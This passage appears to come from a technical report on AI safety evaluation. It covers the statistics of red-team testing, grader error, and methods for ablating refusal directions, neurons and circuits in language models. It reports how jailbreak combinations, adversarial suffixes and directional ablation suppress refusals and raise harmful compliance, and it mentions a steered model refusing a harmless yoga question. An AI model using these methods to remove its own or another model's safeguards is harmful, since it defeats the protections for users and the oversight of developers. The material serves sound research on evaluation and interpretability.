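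A model could refuse all ten plain prompts in a SORRY-Bench category and still comply with a quarter of similar requests. Whole test suites can also be too small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds that, of eight suites, seven have enough prompts to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, but none has enough to rule out 0.1 per cent. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent would show no failures on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73.1 per cent of the time.

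One failure in 299 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. A verifier who wants to allow one failure and still rule out a 1 per cent failure rate needs 473 tests, and has to choose this rule in advance. If the verifier plans on 299 tests and extends to 473 only after seeing a failure, a pathway with a true failure rate of 1 per cent passes 7.6 per cent of the time, because it can pass at either stage.

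### Sample sizes for several pathways at once

The more pathways there are, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass by luck. If ten pathways all had a true rate of 1 per cent and each got 299 tests, at least one would pass every test about 40 per cent of the time. To correct for this, the Bonferroni method divides the permitted error among the pathways. Each of the ten gets 0.5 per cent instead of 5, which requires ln 0.005 / ln 0.99, or 528 clean tests per pathway and 5,280 in all. The rule of three does not apply at this stricter level, but *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version for any level, and here the bound becomes about 5.3/n.

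A verifier needs the correction to clear pathways one by one, for example if a developer intends to enable the seven that passed and block the other three. The correction is unnecessary if the verifier will approve the system only when all ten pathways pass. A system with a bad pathway would then be approved only if that pathway passed, and with 299 tests per pathway the chance of that is less than 5 per cent, however the other nine perform. Testing all ten pathways this way takes 2,990 tests.

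Both rules often reject good systems. If the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent on all ten pathways, a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance of seeing no failures is 5 per cent with 299 tests per pathway and 0.5 per cent with 528. A verifier who expects a low but nonzero rate should therefore plan a larger sample with a fixed allowance for failures.

For all 16,896 cells, the corrected requirement is 1,267 clean tests per cell, or about 21 million in total. The requirement per cell rises slowly with the number of cells, so most of the total comes from having so many cells. Published evaluations rarely include this kind of calculation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

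### What the formulas assume

The calculations treat each test as an independent random draw from the requests that the pathway will receive. Benchmark designers often don't choose prompts at random. For its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons kept prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 systems, ranked them by how many systems had responded safely, and had reviewers pick short, direct ones. The failure rate on such prompts may differ from the rate on real requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and recommended calling such results observed frequencies, not probabilities.

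Paraphrases break the assumption of independence. If a verifier writes ten versions of each of 30 requests, and all ten versions always get the same result, the 300 tests provide no more information than 30 and leave open any rate up to 9.5 per cent. The number of tests also overstates the information they provide when a cell mixes different kinds of request and the verifier tests only one kind thoroughly.

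Models also answer the same prompt differently from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority result over 20 runs of each prompt, and finds that they agree in 92.5 per cent of cases. With three answers per prompt, agreement reaches 95 per cent. But the majority result is too lenient for judging coverage. A prompt that gets a harmful answer in 5 of 20 runs counts as safe, yet someone who asks four times has a 68 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

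The assumption that fails most badly is that nobody is searching for the worst case. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques on Grok 4.5 and found 63 that worked on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in some subject area. They also tried 500 combinations put together by an experienced attacker, and 385 worked. The random sample fairly estimates the success rate for the whole pool, about 6 per cent, but this attacker's rate was 77 per cent.

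### A worked example of grader error

Verifiers usually have a language model grade the answers, and its mistakes change how many tests they need. Timm and colleagues checked their automated grader against human labels on 600 answers. It missed 23.6 per cent of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the other answers as successful.

If a grader with these error rates marks 1,000 answers on a pathway with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, it catches seven or eight of the ten harmful answers and wrongly flags about 23 of the 990 harmless ones. The measured failure rate is 3 per cent, three times the true one, and three-quarters of the flags are wrong. Even a pathway with no harmful answers would produce about seven flags in 299 tests, so it would almost never get a result with no flags.

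People can check every flag to remove the false alarms, but the misses remain, so the verifier sees only 76.4 per cent of the failures. A true failure rate of 1 per cent therefore appears as 0.764 per cent, and ruling it out takes 391 clean tests instead of 299.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for when nobody checks the flags:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

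Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. With a sensitivity of 0.764 and a specificity of 0.977, the correction turns a measured rate of 3.04 per cent back into 1 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because its denominator is then close to zero.

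The formula also fails if the grader's error rates were measured on answers unlike the ones it is marking. In human-labelled checks, the grader for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark missed 16.4 per cent of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones. The benchmark's unsafe-response rate under attack was 18.65 per cent, which the formula turns into an impossible −42 per cent. A grader with those error rates would flag at least 37.9 per cent of all answers, so its false-alarm rate must have been lower on the benchmark than in the checks.

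Error rates also differ between pathways. Timm and colleagues' grader missed about a third of successful attacks in biology but only 11.4 per cent in cybersecurity. An overall accuracy figure can hide these differences, so a verifier needs some human-labelled answers from every pathway.

### Pathways missing from the list

More tests tighten the bounds only for pathways on the list. If nobody thought of a particular way of asking, even five million tests of the listed pathways provide no evidence about it.

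Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks tested only known, predefined risks, while two addressed risks that nobody had foreseen. This is partly because of how people compile lists. Merging ten datasets collects the risks their creators had already considered, and a list based on regulations and company policies omits harms that no rule yet covers. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at scale would have cost too much. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) accordingly describes the results as a floor, and states that a model is not certified secure just because the tests found no reliable jailbreak.

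A verifier can at least test the list, for example by asking people who have not seen it to write harmful requests and counting how many fit no existing cell. If 300 independently written requests all fit, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the share of those people's requests that would fall outside the list. An attacker with different knowledge may still find a request they would never have written. In unlearning, researchers can generate test questions from what the original model knows, but they still cannot certify from queries alone that the knowledge is gone.

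Some safety claims cannot be tested by prompting the model. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* examined 27 documented claims about models and found that for three of them, no prompt could produce a response that objectively confirmed or contradicted the claim.

### Proof instead of sampling

One proposal is that interpretability research should use formal methods to prove guarantees that hold for every input in a bounded domain. For example, a proof might show that the model never produces a token from a specified forbidden set on any prompt of up to 20 tokens. Another guarantee might be that a circuit cannot bypass a guard layer unless a particular internal feature is active. Such a proof would need no confidence level and no assumption about attackers, because it would cover even the worst input in the domain. If the guarantee were false, an exhaustive search would find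 an input that breaks it.

The main objection is scale. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 20 tokens, so a proof has to cover huge groups of inputs at once. Verification tools such as Reluplex and Marabou can do this for networks built from simple components, and researchers have proved some small extracted circuits equivalent to short programs on bounded domains. Standard attention is much harder for these tools. Supporters of the proposal accept that proofs about every possible input to a frontier model are out of reach, and some want to redesign attention to make verification easier.

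*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that even for one prompt, the probability of a harmful answer generally cannot be computed exactly, because there are too many possible answers. The paper looks for rigorous bounds instead. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero, since aligned models so rarely produce harmful output. The paper's method steers generation towards harmful answers and obtains a higher lower bound that is still valid. This bound can prove that a prompt exceeds a permitted rate of harmful answers, but proving coverage would require an upper bound for every prompt on the pathway.

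A proof also needs exact definitions of the domain and of harm. "Every prompt of 20 tokens" is an exact domain, but most request pathways are more like "every request for help with a phishing email," which has no exact boundary. Verifiers still have to test those pathways by sampling.

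## Disabling a component without misleading results

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value, because the later layers still need an input. The measured effect depends partly on that value. Comparing a mechanism "on" and "off" makes sense only if nothing else differs between the two states, and a poor replacement can damage the rest of the model or leave the mechanism partly working.

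### What replaces the component

In the table, A(x) is the component's normal output for a prompt x.

| Method | Replacement for A(x) | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The component may never output anything near zero in normal use |
| Mean ablation | The average of A over a set of reference prompts | The result depends on the reference prompts |
| Resample ablation | A(x′) for another prompt x′, drawn at random | It brings in information about x′ |
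| Counterfactual ablation | A(x*) for a copy of x with one relevant detail changed | It may push the model towards a different answer |
| Optimal ablation | The constant a* that changes the model's predictions least on average | It may keep the behaviour going |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can make a model perform worse. Deletion removes the information A(x) carried about the prompt, and the experimenter wants to measure the effect of this loss. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model may treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

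Suppose a component's output averages 5 and always lies between 4.8 and 5.2. The output carries little information about the prompt, but later layers have adapted to a value near 5. Mean ablation shifts the output by at most 0.2, while zero ablation shifts it by about 5 and may make the model's answer much worse.

Optimal ablation causes the least spoofing possible with a constant replacement. Let g(a) be the average change in the model's predictions when the constant a replaces the component's output A(x), and let a* be the constant that minimises g. Zero ablation has the effect g(0), and resample ablation has the average of g over the sampled values, so neither effect can be smaller than g(a*). Replacing A(x) with a* already removes all the information A(x) carried about the prompt, so any effect beyond g(a*) comes from spoofing.

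Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that it had to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent as large as that of zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as large as that of resample ablation and 33.0 per cent as large as that of mean ablation. Most of the effect measured by zero ablation was therefore a side effect of setting the component's output to zero.

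Counterfactual ablation came close to optimal ablation in that experiment, where the altered prompts contained other random names. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares counterfactual ablation with zero and mean ablation on a larger model. There, it reduced accuracy the most, because the replacement pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

The choice of ablation method affects some conclusions more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, disabled circuits for six tasks in five models and found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation. The choice mattered more in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which compares ways of finding attention heads that can take over from others. Ranking the heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with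 mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's proposed method varied less, scoring from 0.941 to 0.974 across four kinds of replacement. Repeating the main experiment with a second kind of replacement takes little extra work and shows how much the result depends on the choice.

Ablation can also leave a safety mechanism active if the replacement value is computed from the wrong requests. Suppose a refusal signal averages 4 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. If the experimenter replaces the signal with its mean over harmful requests, the replacement is 4, and the "ablated" model still refuses. Optimal ablation can fail in the same way if the intact model refuses every request in the fitting set, because the constant that changes its predictions least is then one that signals refusal. Using the mean over harmless requests avoids this problem.

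### Removing a single direction

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation vector x that lies along a unit vector r (a vector of length 1) and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = x − (x·r)r

The dot product x·r measures how far x extends along r. With r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), the calculation is

x·r = 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3

(x·r)r = 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4)

x′ = (5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4)

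The ablated vector (3.2, −2.4) has no component along r, since 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. If r is a refusal direction and x comes from a harmful request, the later layers no longer receive the refusal signal. A harmless request with the vector (4, −3) already has no component along r, so the ablation doesn't change it. Removing a direction differs from switching off a neuron because it usually changes many coordinates at once. Here, it also changed the second coordinate of x from 0 to −2.4.

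The vector r must have length 1. The vector (3, 4) points the same way, but putting it into the formula unscaled would give (−40, −60).

Removing the direction at one layer may not be enough, because a later component can write it back. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes a direction from layer 40 of a model and removes it at all 80 layers. The formula also sets the amount along r to zero, which may be an unusual value for the model. If harmless requests have an average amount m along r, adding mr to x′ gives a directional version of mean ablation.

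Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a study of political censorship in language models, adds a strength α:

x′ = x − α(x·r)r

At strength α, the amount left along r is (1 − α)(x·r). A strength of 1 removes it, and a strength of 2 reverses it, from 3 to −3 in the example. Frank tried strengths from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B. Most refusals persisted at 2, and all had disappeared by 8. By the formula, a strength of 8 leaves seven times the original amount, pointing the opposite way. This shows that an experimenter can push the model away from refusing, but not that the model stops refusing when the signal is absent.

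### Activations the model never produces

A replacement activation can be abnormal even when each number in it is normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the disc's edge. Replacing the second coordinate of the first vector with that of the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre.

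Some abnormal activations are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate pathways that real prompts never activate. An ablated model might then answer a harmful request because the abnormal activation disrupted how it processed the request, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the missing component had been preventing the answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra routes to the expected answer in four language models. An abnormal activation could trigger these routes, but they stayed inactive on the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. They then tested whether distance from normal activations could identify the interventions that had produced the expected answer through a planted route. On a task about pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than guessing in every model. An activation that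 looks normal where the experimenter changed it can still have abnormal effects later in the model.

Their alternative test holds the later neurons within the ranges they have in normal runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the result remains. It worked well when individual neurons had left their normal ranges, but was much less reliable on the larger models when only the combination of neuron values was abnormal.

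How often this happens in unmodified models is uncertain. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent on a grammar task for one kind of optimised intervention, which Liu and Chen had barred from using the main signal. Optimisation also found the planted routes readily. On the pronoun task, when the abnormal activity was visible in single neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful optimised interventions depended on those routes. An experimenter who obtains a direction by optimising for the desired result therefore has more reason to check the later layers.

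### An empty intervention, then a random one

The first control is to run the whole ablation procedure with no component selected. The output should match the intact model's. If it doesn't, the code is changing something it shouldn't, for example by rounding numbers or writing to the wrong position. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) uses four such checks, one of which replaces an activation with a stored copy of itself.

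Next, the experimenter disables a random set of components of the same size and type. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this comparison matters. The study searched for refusal circuits in three models by learning an on-off switch for each feed-forward neuron. The selected neurons had to produce refusals by themselves, and the remaining neurons had to produce harmful answers. Each circuit contained under 1 per cent of the neurons.

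The researchers zeroed the neurons in each circuit, then zeroed a random set that matched the circuit's neuron count in every weight matrix. An intervention that changed nothing reproduced the original output exactly. The table gives the results on 159 harmful requests.

| Outcome | Model | Intact | Circuit ablated | Random set ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Llama-3-8B | 55.35% | 0% | 37.74% |
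| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.01% | 0.63% | 22.64% |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.85% | 0.63% | 42.14% |
| Harmful compliance | Llama-3-8B | 48.43% | 91.19% | 49.06% |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.70% | 88.68% | 64.15% |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.14% | 88.05% | 35.22% |

The Llama and Qwen models had no safety training, which helps to explain why they gave so many harmful answers when intact. Without the last column, the circuits in these two models would look equally important, since ablating either one removes practically every refusal. Li and Subramani use a measure that takes the random set into account, which for refusal becomes

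(refusal with random set ablated − refusal with circuit ablated) / refusal when intact

This gives 0.68 for Llama but only 0.36 for Qwen. Ablating neurons that nobody had linked to refusal also produces much of the fall in Qwen's refusals.

The harmful-compliance rates show that refusals can fall with almost no increase in harmful answers. Ablating the random set in Llama removed 28 refusals, but the number of harmful answers rose by only one, from 77 to 78. After ablation, 60 of the 159 answers were refusals and 78 were harmful, so at least 21 were neither. Those answers could have been harmless, irrelevant or incoherent, and Yu and colleagues report no coherence figures for the ablated models. In the intact model, the two rates add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least six answers were counted as both refusals and harmful.

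In Qwen, ablating the random set raised harmful compliance by 31.5 percentage points, compared with 56.0 for ablating the circuit. If the two kinds of damage add up, only the remaining 24.5 points are specific to the circuit. By the same calculation, 42.1 of the 42.8 points in Llama are specific to the circuit. Ablating the random set made Mistral slightly safer.

These subtractions rely on one random set per model, which may not be typical. If a circuit were no different from a random set, it would still have a larger effect than all k random sets with probability 1/(k + 1). That is 50 per cent for one random set, 9 per cent for ten and 5 per cent for nineteen. The wide gaps in Llama and Mistral are better evidence than the ranking alone, but one set is not enough to estimate how much random sets vary.

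The effect of ablating random directions also varies between models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), ablating them raised harmful compliance from 22 to 45 per cent in the smallest model but did not reduce refusal in the others. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) examines whether models can detect that an attacker wrote the start of their answer. In four models, ablating the refusal direction impaired this ability more than ablating any of ten random directions, but in Qwen3-14B a random direction had a comparable effect.

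A random direction can also be too weak a control. In a space with d dimensions, it captures on average 1/d of a vector's squared length. With 4,096 dimensions, ablation typically removes a part only about 1.6 per cent as long as the vector, while the part along a refusal direction may be far longer. An experimenter should at least confirm that the control has an effect. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction altered the text of 42 out of 50 answers but hardly affected the behaviour under study, which occurred in 19 answers instead of 21. Frank also uses directions for sentiment and formality as controls, since they have a meaning but no obvious link to censorship.

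### Coherence, unrelated abilities and strength

The next check, after the random control, is whether the answers make sense. Frank removed a direction associated with political sensitivity from Qwen3-8B, and the model stopped refusing. Of 96 answers from the ablated model, 39 per cent described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, 19 per cent were garbled, and only 1 per cent were accurate. Counting only refusals would make this look like a clean removal of censorship. In a safety test, a grader could similarly mistake confident but useless instructions for harmful compliance.

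The experimenter also has to test unrelated abilities, because coherent answers do not show that the ablation was specific. Li and Subramani compared the effect of ablating a task's own circuit with that of ablating circuits for other tasks. When circuits were made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the effects differed by an average of only 0.7 percentage points under one of their two circuit-finding methods. These circuits shared many feed-forward blocks, which the model needed for almost everything. The difference was 29.4 points when circuits were made of single neurons.

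A random control does not detect this problem. The shared blocks were in the circuit, and Li and Subramani drew their random sets from outside it, so the control never included those blocks. For a refusal circuit, suitable checks include testing the model on arithmetic, general knowledge and ordinary harmless requests.

The last control is to vary the strength of the ablation. A targeted effect should appear before the model starts to break down. In Frank's experiment, refusal vanished at a strength of 8 and coherence suffered at 20, so the result is easier to interpret between those strengths. High strengths can make even an irrelevant direction look important. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing activations along random directions had no effect at moderate strength, but at very high strength one of three directions partly collapsed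 refusal.

Experimenters should choose the ablation strength using prompts that are not in the test set. Choosing the strength that removes the most refusals from the test set will exaggerate the effect. Frank found that four of the eight prompts in one test had also been used to set the strength, then repeated the experiment with separate sets and confirmed the result.

### Refusal wording and harmful answers

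An ablation can pass all these controls and still mislead if the experimenter measures the wrong outcome. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for neurons that control refusal in Qwen3-4B. They scored each neuron on two factors, how strongly it favoured opening words such as "Sorry" over words such as "Sure", and how much its activity changed when they swapped letters in a harmful keyword. They then disabled the 50 highest-scoring neurons out of 350,208.

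Ablating the neurons reduced the model's preference for refusal openings by 64 per cent on the 16 prompts that Liu and colleagues had used to find them. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 per cent. On 200 new harmful prompts, the preference fell by 2 per cent when 10 neurons were ablated, 40 per cent with 20 and 57 per cent with 50. By these measures, Liu and colleagues had found a small and specific safety mechanism.

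Ablating the 50 neurons changed the response format on 80 per cent of 520 harmful prompts, but only 3 of the full answers complied, and all 3 contained disclaimers. In 296 cases, the model replaced a stock refusal with a warning. For example, neither the intact nor the ablated model gave instructions when asked for a hacking tutorial. The intact model said it was unable to assist, while the ablated model explained that hacking is illegal and can have severe legal consequences.

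A test that searched for stock refusal phrases would have shown a collapse in safety, although the rate of harmful compliance was only 0.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues classed another 96 answers as unclear, including one that began an article on "The Climate Change Myth". If a stricter grader counted all 96 as harmful, the rate would be 19 per cent. Even then, most of the change in wording did not involve harmful content.

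Another result in the same study shows how much the test procedure matters. The intact model refused 14 of the 16 original prompts. With the same 50 neurons disabled, Liu and colleagues counted 12 of those 14 as switching to compliance, based on answers of up to 60 tokens. The prompts were different, but the result more likely differs from the 3 in 520 because the short test counted warnings as compliance. Someone who saw only the short test would think that these neurons were almost the only thing preventing harmful answers.

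A mechanism can also be active without showing up in refusal counts. Frank found that two Qwen3.5 models refused none of 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, while the earlier Qwen3-8B had refused 4. But an automated grader gave the newer models' answers the highest possible score for repeating the government's position, so the models had not become more open. A safety mechanism could similarly make a model leave out dangerous details without refusing, and ablating it would then change the harmful-compliance rate much more than the refusal rate.

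### What a report on an ablation should state

A reader needs at least the following to interpret an ablation:

- which component the researchers disabled, at which layers and token positions, and which prompts they used to find it
- what they put in its place, including the reference prompts behind any mean or sample
- the strength of the ablation, how they chose it, and the results at lower and higher strengths
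- whether an empty intervention reproduced the intact model's output
- how many random controls they ran, what they matched (number, type, layer or size of change), and the range of results
- the refusal rate, harmful-compliance rate and share of incoherent answers for the intact, ablated and control models, with the number of tests on each request pathway
- how long the answers were, and how the grader treated warnings, disclaimers and unclear cases
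- scores on unrelated abilities before and after the ablation

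## Refusal directions tested by type of request

Much of the evidence about refusal directions comes from ablating one direction and measuring refusals on a mixed set of harmful requests. Studies from 2026 have started to separate the results by type of request or to compute a direction for each type. Their findings differ on how many directions refusal depends on, partly because the researchers computed their directions from different requests.

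### Computing the direction

Researchers usually compute a refusal direction as a difference in means. They run the model on some harmful requests and some harmless ones, record the activations at the same layer and token position each time, and subtract one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

In a two-dimensional example, two harmful requests give the activations (5, 6) and (7, 4), which average (6, 5). Two harmless requests give (2, 1) and (4, 1), which average (3, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

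The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common, such as the format of the prompts. It keeps what differs on average, which includes harm, and also topic and tone unless the researchers have matched the sets for them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" could represent a concept such as "harm" or "danger".

The direction also depends on the mix of requests. If type i supplies a share wᵢ of the harmful requests, and dᵢ is the difference in means for that type alone, then

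r = Σ wᵢdᵢ

Suppose fraud requests shift the activations by (10, 0) and weapons requests shift them by (0, 10). If 95 per cent of the harmful set is fraud requests and the rest is weapons requests, r = (9.5, 0.5), which is almost the fraud direction. Ablating it would hardly affect the weapons signal. An equal mix gives r = (5, 5), and ablating that would remove half of each signal.

If a signal lies along one direction and an experimenter ablates another, a fraction 1 − c² of the signal remains along its own direction. Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is the dot product of their unit vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At c = 0.5, 75 per cent of the signal remains.

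### What "necessary and sufficient" meant in 2024

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then used 32 more of each to choose the candidate that best removed refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model little.

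Arditi and colleagues tested the chosen direction on new instructions. Ablating it reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and adding it made the models refuse 100 harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous. They concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

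"Necessary" here means that the models mostly stopped refusing those 100 instructions once the direction was removed. The result is one average per model, so it could hide a type of request that the model still refuses. "Sufficient" means that adding the direction can trigger a refusal, though other directions might trigger one too.

Coverage also requires every type of harmful request to produce enough of the signal in the intact model, which neither test examines. In another experiment from the same study, the researchers took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B refused and appended an adversarial suffix, a meaningless-looking string that an attacker has optimised to prevent refusal. Activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The model was intact, but the attention heads that contributed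 most to the signal attended to the suffix instead of the harmful instruction. The experiment covers only one suffix and one model, but it shows that activation along a necessary and sufficient direction can still be low for a harmful request.

### Directions for eleven types of request

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 types of request in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. For each direction, they used 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless prompts.

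Six of the types concern safety or content policy: general harmful requests, a second set of requests with safety concerns, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Four others have little to do with harm and consist of questions that treat the model as a person, incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, and tasks the model cannot do, such as transcribing audio. The remaining type comes from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

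In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these 11 directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, although individual pairs ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so most of these directions are clearly related. They still differ by more than sampling variation would explain, since the cosines averaged between 0.96 and 0.99 when Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from fresh samples of the same type of request.

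The directions for the six safety and policy types are more similar to each other than to those for the four types that have little to do with harm. The average cosine is 0.77 across the 15 pairs within the six, compared with 0.47 between the two groups. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes are especially close, at 0.92. Much of the variation among the directions is therefore between refusing because a request is harmful and declining for some other reason.

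The prompts' topics do not seem to explain the differences, since each type of request covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11 types. Joad and colleagues also rewrote the prompts behind some directions, keeping the topic but inviting a different reason for refusing. After one such rewrite, adding the new direction made Gemma cite its own limitations in 26 of 50 refusals of harmful requests, up from 6. Two of the six kinds of rewrite produced no such shift.

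Adding any of the original directions to Gemma had a similar effect on how often it refused. At full strength, with each one, the model refused at least 92 per cent of both harmful and harmless prompts. The stated reasons varied more between directions. All 25 sampled refusals cited the model's own nature when the added direction was the one for questions that treat the model as a person, and all 25 cited safety or ethics when it was the one for general harmful requests.

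Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. The comparison works best at high strength, where refusal is close to 100 per cent and the directions have little room to differ. At one intermediate strength, Gemma refused 38 per cent of the harmless prompts with some directions and 82 per cent with another.

### The ablation results and their two safety directions

Removing the directions gave much less uniform results. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing, using the figures from Joad and colleagues' main text.

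| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Requests with safety concerns | 59.5 | 32.0 | 0.4 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| Unqualified advice | 8.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Treating the model as a person | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
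| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| No determinate answer | 2.6 | 22.3 | 1.3 |
| Unsupported tasks | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| XSTest | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| "Mixed" direction | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Directions from a single type of request flipped between 0 and 73.5 per cent of the refusals, while the mixed direction flipped 69.5 to 87.1 per cent. Joad and colleagues infer that the types share a refusal component, which a direction from any one type captures poorly.

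Their appendix makes the last row harder to interpret. The main text attributes it to a direction built from equal numbers of prompts of all 11 types, but the appendix gives the same three figures for other sets of prompts. The Qwen figure belongs to a direction from 32 selected prompts in WildGuardMix, a single safety dataset. The figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five results for directions from specially filtered prompts. The evenly mixed directions flipped an average of only 35.0 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 37.9 in Llama and 45.8 in Gemma. In Qwen, the result varied from 16.8 to 63.8 per cent depending on which prompts were in the sample. (The XSTest figure for Qwen also differs, at 91.8 per cent in the appendix.)

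The results for the safety direction also conflict. According to the main text, ablating it makes safety refusals collapse, and a separate test with 47 refused prompts of each type supports this. In Gemma, refusal fell to zero for hate speech, help with crimes and inappropriate topics, and to 11 per cent for general harmful requests. It stayed between 34 and 45 per cent for the four types that have little to do with harm. Yet in the table above, the direction from general harmful requests flips only 1.8 per cent of Gemma's refusals.

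These are most likely two different directions, both derived from safety prompts. In the appendix, the direction from the 32 selected WildGuardMix prompts removes 95.7 per cent of Gemma's refusals on the safety and policy types and XSTest combined, and 25.0 per cent of its other refusals. That direction could have produced the collapse. The weak direction in the table's first row comes from a different sample of prompts in the same dataset.

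On the same Gemma test pool, one direction from WildGuardMix flipped 1.8 per cent of refusals and another flipped 75.8 per cent. A direction may therefore fail because the researchers computed it from an unhelpful sample, and a better sample could reveal one direction with a broad effect. This possibility weakens the table's evidence for several separate mechanisms.

Adding the hate speech direction to Gemma made the model refuse every prompt, but ablating it flipped only 0.4 per cent of refusals, apparently a single prompt. The direction was therefore sufficient for refusal but not necessary, either for hate speech or for anything else in the pool. A model may hardly use a direction even if adding it triggers refusal.

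The test pool contains only prompts that a model refused before the ablation, so it leaves out harmful requests that were already getting answers. Joad and colleagues describe the pool for Llama once as 203 prompts that Llama refused and once as 256 prompts that a Qwen model refused, and the published percentages fit 256. The pool may therefore include prompts that Llama was already answering. Those would count as flipped whichever direction the researchers removed, which could account for part of the 14 to 22 per cent in most of Llama's column.

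The table counts refusals, not harmful answers. If a model stops refusing to transcribe audio it cannot hear, its answer may be useless but is unlikely to be dangerous. The study also does not report results for every direction on every type of request, so it does not show whether the crime direction mainly controls refusals of crime requests or refusals in general.

### A shared core and specialised features

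Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for parts that the 11 directions have in common. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature may respond to something recognisable, such as requests for harassment, but its label is only an interpretation of the prompts that activate it most.

The dictionary for one layer of Gemma has 16,384 features. For each of the 11 types of request, the researchers listed the 1,000 features whose activity was most clearly higher on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. In each of the three layers they examined, between 878 and 893 features appeared on every list. They interpret these as a reusable core. Other features were specific to a few types, such as crime instructions, stock tips or audio translation.

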